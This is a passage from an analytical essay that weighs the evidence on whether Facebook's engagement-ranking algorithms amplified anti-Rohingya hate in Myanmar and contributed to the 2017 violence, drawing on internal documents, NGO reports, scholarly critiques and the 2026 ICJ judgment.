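Another often-quoted finding, from an internal Facebook presentation of 2016, is that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the presentation in 2020, and Amnesty International cites it. The presentation also reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups, so the 64 per cent almost certainly describes German groups too, although the quoted sentence does not name a country. There is no sign that anyone measured this share in Myanmar.

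Even for Germany, the figure probably overstates how many people joined only because of the algorithms. Suppose 1,000 people join extremist groups, 640 of them after Facebook recommends the groups. If a quarter of the 640 would have joined anyway, the recommendations added 480 members. It would also help to know the figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also accounted for 64 per cent of joins to gardening groups, the software was promoting groups in general rather than favouring extremist ones.

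The presentation is more useful as evidence of what the company knew. It was written in the year of the first clearance operations and contains the statement "Our recommendation systems grow the problem".

### The warnings from 2012 to 2017

Outsiders had been warning the company for longer, and BSR traced complaints from civil society groups back to 2012. Amnesty International documents repeated approaches to Facebook between 2012 and 2017, including several visits by activists to its headquarters in California, and says the activists explicitly told the company it risked contributing to genocide. During the Mandalay riots of 2014, Myanmar's authorities reportedly blocked Facebook only after repeated attempts to reach its staff failed. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin.

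In June 2017, two months before the worst of the violence, Facebook employees visited Myanmar and met Victoire Rio, who worked at a technology centre in Yangon. Rio told them that the system for reporting dangerous posts was not working. They replied that a review took six hours on average. Rio's team then tested the system and found that most reports took more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all.

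Rio's warning was about posts that Facebook failed to remove, so it does not show that the algorithms promoted them. But slow moderation makes any amplification worse, because the ranking can keep promoting a post as long as it stays up.

In a 2014 academic paper, Matt Schissler warned that the "invisible algorithms" that filtered what people saw could drive extremism in Myanmar and strengthen the justifications for mass violence. Facebook's employees may never have read it, but by 2016 they had their own presentation about recommendations and extremist groups. This weakens the defence that the company had heard only general complaints about hate speech.

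### The data that would settle it

The algorithms probably amplified anti-Rohingya posts in Myanmar. Those posts drew heavy engagement, Facebook's ranking rewarded engagement, and the company's measures of hate improved when its employees removed part of the ranking in experiments in 2019. The weak point is applying those results to Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, but the inference is fairly safe because software can learn that people share a post without processing the Burmese text. Moderation software does need to process the language, so Facebook may have been able to promote posts in Myanmar well before it could police them.

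Nobody outside the company can say how large the effect was. Harari's figure of 53 per cent for auto-played videos does come from Myanmar, but it covers videos of every kind, and does not show how many of them attacked the Rohingya. Meta could narrow the gap with four kinds of record from 2016 and 2017:

- **Views.** For each hateful post, how many people saw it because they followed its author, because a friend shared it, or because Facebook recommended or auto-played it. Investigators would have to match pasted copies of the same text.
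- **Ranking scores.** With the old scores and weights, engineers could rebuild a sample of feeds, arrange the same posts by date, and compare how many people would probably have seen the hateful ones.
- **Group joins.** The share of new members who came through recommendations, for MaBaTha's groups and for ordinary groups in Myanmar.
- **Tests.** The results of any experiment in which Facebook gave some users in Myanmar a different ranking from others.

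The best evidence would be an experiment comparing two groups of users who differed only in what the software showed them. Facebook's employees knew how to make such comparisons, and one wrote in 2019 that they could get "a decent sense" of whether a change to the ranking was increasing hate speech. Facebook said in 2018 that it was preserving data for investigators, including content from the accounts and pages it had removed in Myanmar. But without records of what users viewed, investigators cannot tell from that content what the algorithms did.

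## Whether Facebook changed the course of the violence

Facebook's algorithms may have given anti-Rohingya posts millions of extra views, but the army might have attacked the same villages and killed as many people without those views. The *Spectator*'s review of *Nexus* objected that experts assign Facebook a smaller role than Harari does. Another review summarized his claim as being that the algorithm "caused the slaughter", which goes well beyond what he argues. But his argument does require the algorithms to have made some difference to the violence, because otherwise they would have no share of the blame.

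For that, three things must be true:

1. The algorithms showed people more hatred of the Rohingya than they would otherwise have seen.
2. The extra hatred changed what some people believed or did.
3. Those changes affected what soldiers and mobs did to the Rohingya.

The counterfactual test for each link is whether the later step would still have happened, or been as bad, without the earlier one. Harari's claim is about Facebook's ranking of posts, so the right comparison is with a Myanmar where people used Facebook just as much but saw the newest posts first. Many writers instead imagine a Myanmar without Facebook. That tests whether the platform mattered, and it could have mattered because of its fake accounts or its sheer popularity, whatever the algorithms did.

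A large change in opinion can also have little effect on violence. Suppose that in 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithms showed extra hateful posts to 5 million of its 15 million users in Myanmar, and that these posts turned 1% of those 5 million, or 50,000 people, from indifferent to actively hostile toward the Rohingya. If all 50,000 lived in Yangon, they could have cheered the army on, but they would not have burned any houses in Rakhine. If 500 of them lived next to Rohingya villages, those 500 might have contributed more to the violence than the other 49,500.

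The first link is probably real, based on Amnesty International's findings and what Facebook's employees wrote about the ranking. The other two are harder to establish.

### Hatred that was already mainstream

Much of the sceptics' case comes from *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* (2018), published by the American think tank New America. It argues that Facebook's problem in the United States was that it let fringe views go viral, whereas in Myanmar the mainstream view was already racist and the authorities often spread false stories themselves. State and private media called the Rohingya "Bengali terrorists" during the clearance operations. In 2016 a state-backed newspaper, the *Global New Light of Myanmar*, referred to them in veiled terms as "detestable human fleas". The article attributes the hostility to decades of mostly offline propaganda and argues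 that hateful messages would have reached millions of people without Facebook, "perhaps just as quickly and effectively".

That last step is doubtful. The *Global New Light* is an English-language newspaper, so it is a poor example of a way to reach millions of people in Myanmar. Broadcasts in Burmese reached far more people, but a state broadcast can't show listeners that thousands of ordinary people agree with it, as a post with thousands of reactions can.

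New America concedes more than its title suggests, accepting that hate speech on Facebook "demonstrably contributed" to a public mood that excused and even praised the army's brutality. In *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018) quotes a similar finding from the UN mission, that hate speech had helped create a climate in which people "may become more receptive to incitement". The mission's finding covers all hate speech, including sermons and magazines, so it does not isolate Facebook's contribution, let alone that of its algorithms.

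Experiments provide evidence that a feed can affect people. Douek cites one, carried out with Facebook's help, in which changing the posts in users' feeds changed their mood, and another in which prompts on Facebook raised voter turnout. The average effects were small, and neither experiment came close to testing whether a feed can make someone approve of driving out a minority. Still, they make it hard to maintain that what people saw on Facebook had no influence on them.

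### Schissler and the "traitors"

Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, thinks that most writers on Facebook and the Rohingya have studied too narrow a set of posts, those about the victims. He notes, for example, that a 2020 study by Jenifer Whitten-Woodring and colleagues in the *International Journal of Press/Politics* discussed only speech of that kind. He argues that hate speech and misinformation are moral categories, objectionable whether or not they cause anything. Finding out which posts helped cause violence requires examining their effects, and some posts with large effects may not have mentioned the Rohingya.

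Schissler's main example is in-group policing, a term from genocide studies for the pressure that people put on members of their own group to support violence, or at least not to oppose it. Killing on the scale of a genocide needs a coalition in which some members are eager, but many are indifferent, ambivalent or reluctant, and others have to pressure them to go along. He objects to treating ethnic groups like billiard balls that collide as soon as someone incites them.

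The posts Schissler examined called people "traitors", questioned their loyalty and treated them as outsiders to the Buddhist majority. The attacks on women were especially severe and degrading. The UN mission had recorded some similar posts, including ones that called the local staff of international organisations traitors. But it treated those posts as evidence of hostility to the international community and discussed the pressure on human rights defenders as a threat to free expression. Schissler argues that the posts and the pressure also helped to mobilise people for violence.

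He draws on public evidence and on what he observed while working in Myanmar during the five years before the attacks. He finds that Facebook changed in-group policing because it let people turn threats into public displays. A man who posts a threat under a neighbour's photograph frightens her, as he would in private, but he also warns everyone she knows.

This answers the sceptics as well as criticising Facebook's accusers. Even if hatred of the Rohingya was already nearly universal, Facebook could still have made a difference. People who dislike a minority may still object when soldiers burn its villages, and Facebook could have helped to silence them without making anybody more hostile. So looking beyond hate speech does not clear Facebook, and may give the Rohingya who are suing Meta another kind of harm to cite.

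Schissler's argument is less informative about the algorithms. Under engagement ranking, a hundred comments calling someone a traitor would tend to push the quarrel up other people's feeds, so the ranking could have shown a threat to more people. But a threat can also intimidate when only the target and her friends see it, which doesn't require ranking. It is also hard to measure how many people kept quiet out of fear, because they left no posts to count.

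### An operation planned by the army

The sceptics' case is much stronger at the third link. New America objects that blaming Facebook makes the events of 2017 sound like a riot between neighbours, when they were "a calibrated military campaign". The worst atrocities took place far from most of the people sharing hateful posts, in areas where up to 91 per cent of the population was Rohingya. The army flew in extra troops in early August, so the burst of online activity around ARSA's attack on 25 August came too late to explain the build-up.

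The army had also driven Rohingya into Bangladesh before Facebook existed, more than 200,000 in 1978 and nearly 250,000 in 1991. New America describes widespread killing, torture and rape in both campaigns.

The expulsions of 1978 and 1991 are very good evidence that the army could have attacked the Rohingya in 2017 without Facebook, but weaker evidence that the attack would have been as bad. Nearly 725,000 people fled in the year after August 2017, about three times as many as in 1991, and anyone who relies on the earlier expulsions has to explain the difference. A more hostile public is only one of many possible reasons. Others include the army's own plans and the pretext that ARSA gave it.

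One reply to the sceptics is that soldiers did not act alone, since Rakhine men often came with them to the villages. In its November 2026 judgment, the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had failed to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside its security forces, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a summary by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. Even in an area that was 91 per cent Rohingya, 9,000 of every 100,000 people were not, and a few hundred of them would have been enough to help burn a village.

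At least one soldier used Facebook to call for violence. *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) reports that The Gambia, which brought the case against Myanmar, cited a video posted there in August 2017. In it, a soldier promised to "clear the villages where those animals live" and urged his listeners to bring swords if they could carry them. Soldiers had guns, so he was presumably speaking to civilians. The video makes it more believable that Facebook helped to recruit local men. Showing that it did would require knowing how many of the men who joined in used Facebook, what they saw there, and whether their villages behaved differently from similar ones without a mobile signal. Many Rakhine villagers had also lived through the violence of 2012 and had heard monks and politicians denounce the Rohingya in person.

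### The army's own Facebook pages

The army was also one of the main sources of the hatred on Facebook. Douek describes an investigation by Paul Mozur of the *New York Times*, who reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked shifts in a secret military operation on the platform. They built large followings for pages and accounts with no visible link to the army, then filled them with false stories and hate propaganda. The aim was often to make people feel vulnerable, so that they would look to the army for protection. After the report, Facebook removed more of these pages, which had been presented as independent sources of entertainment, beauty tips and information. Together they had about 1.35 million followers.

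This complicates Harari's argument, because a hateful post could reach a very large audience without an algorithm picking it out. Someone who followed a beauty page run by soldiers could have seen its propaganda even in a feed sorted by date. Mozur also reported researchers' estimate that two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar began with the military. If that is roughly right, most of it came from people who were using Facebook as a tool to achieve a purpose.

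The estimate concerns where the hate speech started, though, and the algorithms could still have spread it much further. Soldiers who wanted attention had good reason to write posts that the ranking would promote. Douek adds that nobody can know how much of the remaining third ordinary users would have written without the army's propaganda encouraging them.

The secret pages also weaken one of the sceptics' claims. New America describes the army as "operating outside the constraints of public opinion", but an army that did not need public support would hardly have assigned hundreds of people to influence it. The generals shared power with an elected government from 2016, and hatred of the Rohingya may have helped them look like the nation's protectors. It may also have made it risky for civilian politicians to object to the clearance operations.

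Public opinion could plausibly have affected an army operation in this way, but that doesn't show that the generals would have held back if the public had been less hostile. Their predecessors ordered the earlier expulsions when the army ruled without an elected government. The generals may have wanted public support for a decision they had already made.

### What the International Court of Justice found

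The court's judgment of 19 November 2026 is the most authoritative account of the attacks so far. YAC News' *World court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* (2026) reports that the judges found genocide by nine votes to six, the court's first such finding against a state. The court hears only disputes between states, so Meta was not a party and the judges could not have held it liable.

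Meta did provide evidence. According to the human rights group Fortify Rights (2026), a senior executive described in an affidavit how the company had banned the Facebook page of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and scores of accounts linked to the military. The IIMM gave both sides a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. At the January hearings, The Gambia's lawyers argued that hate campaigns run through fake accounts had "targeted" the Rohingya "for destruction" (Hunt, 2026, *International Court*).

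Eight of the 646 paragraphs in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) come under the heading "Facebook military network". Staschen (2026) counted 37 mentions of Facebook in the judgment and quotes the court's finding that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network. The judges also described how other prominent people used Facebook to spread hatred before and after the operations began, according to El País' *Facebook, la herramienta clave del genocidio contra los rohinyás* (2026).

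These findings are about what people did with Facebook. None of the judgment's headings mentions Meta or algorithms, and the judges did not need to work out how Facebook ranked posts to decide whether Myanmar had committed genocide. The judgment therefore supports the view that Facebook was an instrument of the army, but it does not refute Harari, because Facebook's algorithms could also have promoted the army's posts.

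The International Court of Justice used the hate speech mainly as evidence of intent. Governments rarely announce that they mean to destroy a group, so judges infer it from what officials did and said. According to Fortify Rights, Myanmar's lawyers did not deny that social media had helped to promote hatred, but argued that hate speech was irrelevant to intent. The court listed hate speech among the relevant factors. The news agency AFP reported in *'Fuelling hatred': Myanmar genocide ruling spotlights general turned president* (2026) that Min Aung Hlaing, now Myanmar's president, comes up repeatedly in the ruling.

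Evidence of intent is different from evidence of cause. If a general calls a people vermin and then orders an attack on them, his words help to show what he wanted, even if they persuaded nobody. The court may have gone further. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports its view that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts. That would support the third link for hate speech in general. But Facebook was widely used in Myanmar only in the last few years of that period, and a finding about the whole period doesn't show what share of the contribution, if any, was Facebook's.

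### Mandalay and the refugees abroad

The link between a post and an attack is much closer in the Mandalay riots of 2014, which broke out the day after Wirathu shared the false rape accusation. The accusation was new, so old prejudice cannot explain why the riots started when they did. The rioters were civilians who needed a reason to gather, unlike soldiers with orders. Without the accusation, they probably would not have rioted in Mandalay that day.

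In Mandalay the first link is the weak one, because Wirathu's followers could have seen the post in any kind of feed. The 2012 killings in Rakhine also show that a rumour could bring out a mob when few people in Myanmar had Facebook. Although Mandalay is good evidence that a Facebook post can help to start a riot, it gives little reason to think that an algorithm helped to start this one.

The clearance operations differed from the violence in Mandalay in that no single post set them off, the army had prepared for them, and soldiers did most of the killing. Any effect Facebook had would have built up over years, by increasing public support, frightening dissenters and encouraging local volunteers. Such an effect is much harder to detect than that of one false accusation on one city.

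The effect of social media posts on violence may be easier to study in future cases. Hate speech and intimidation like those that preceded the 2017 attacks are surging in Southeast Asian countries that have taken in Rohingya refugees, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026). When civilians there attack refugees, investigators do not have to separate the effect of a post from the effect of a planned military campaign. They would still need the platforms' records of why the attackers saw the post.
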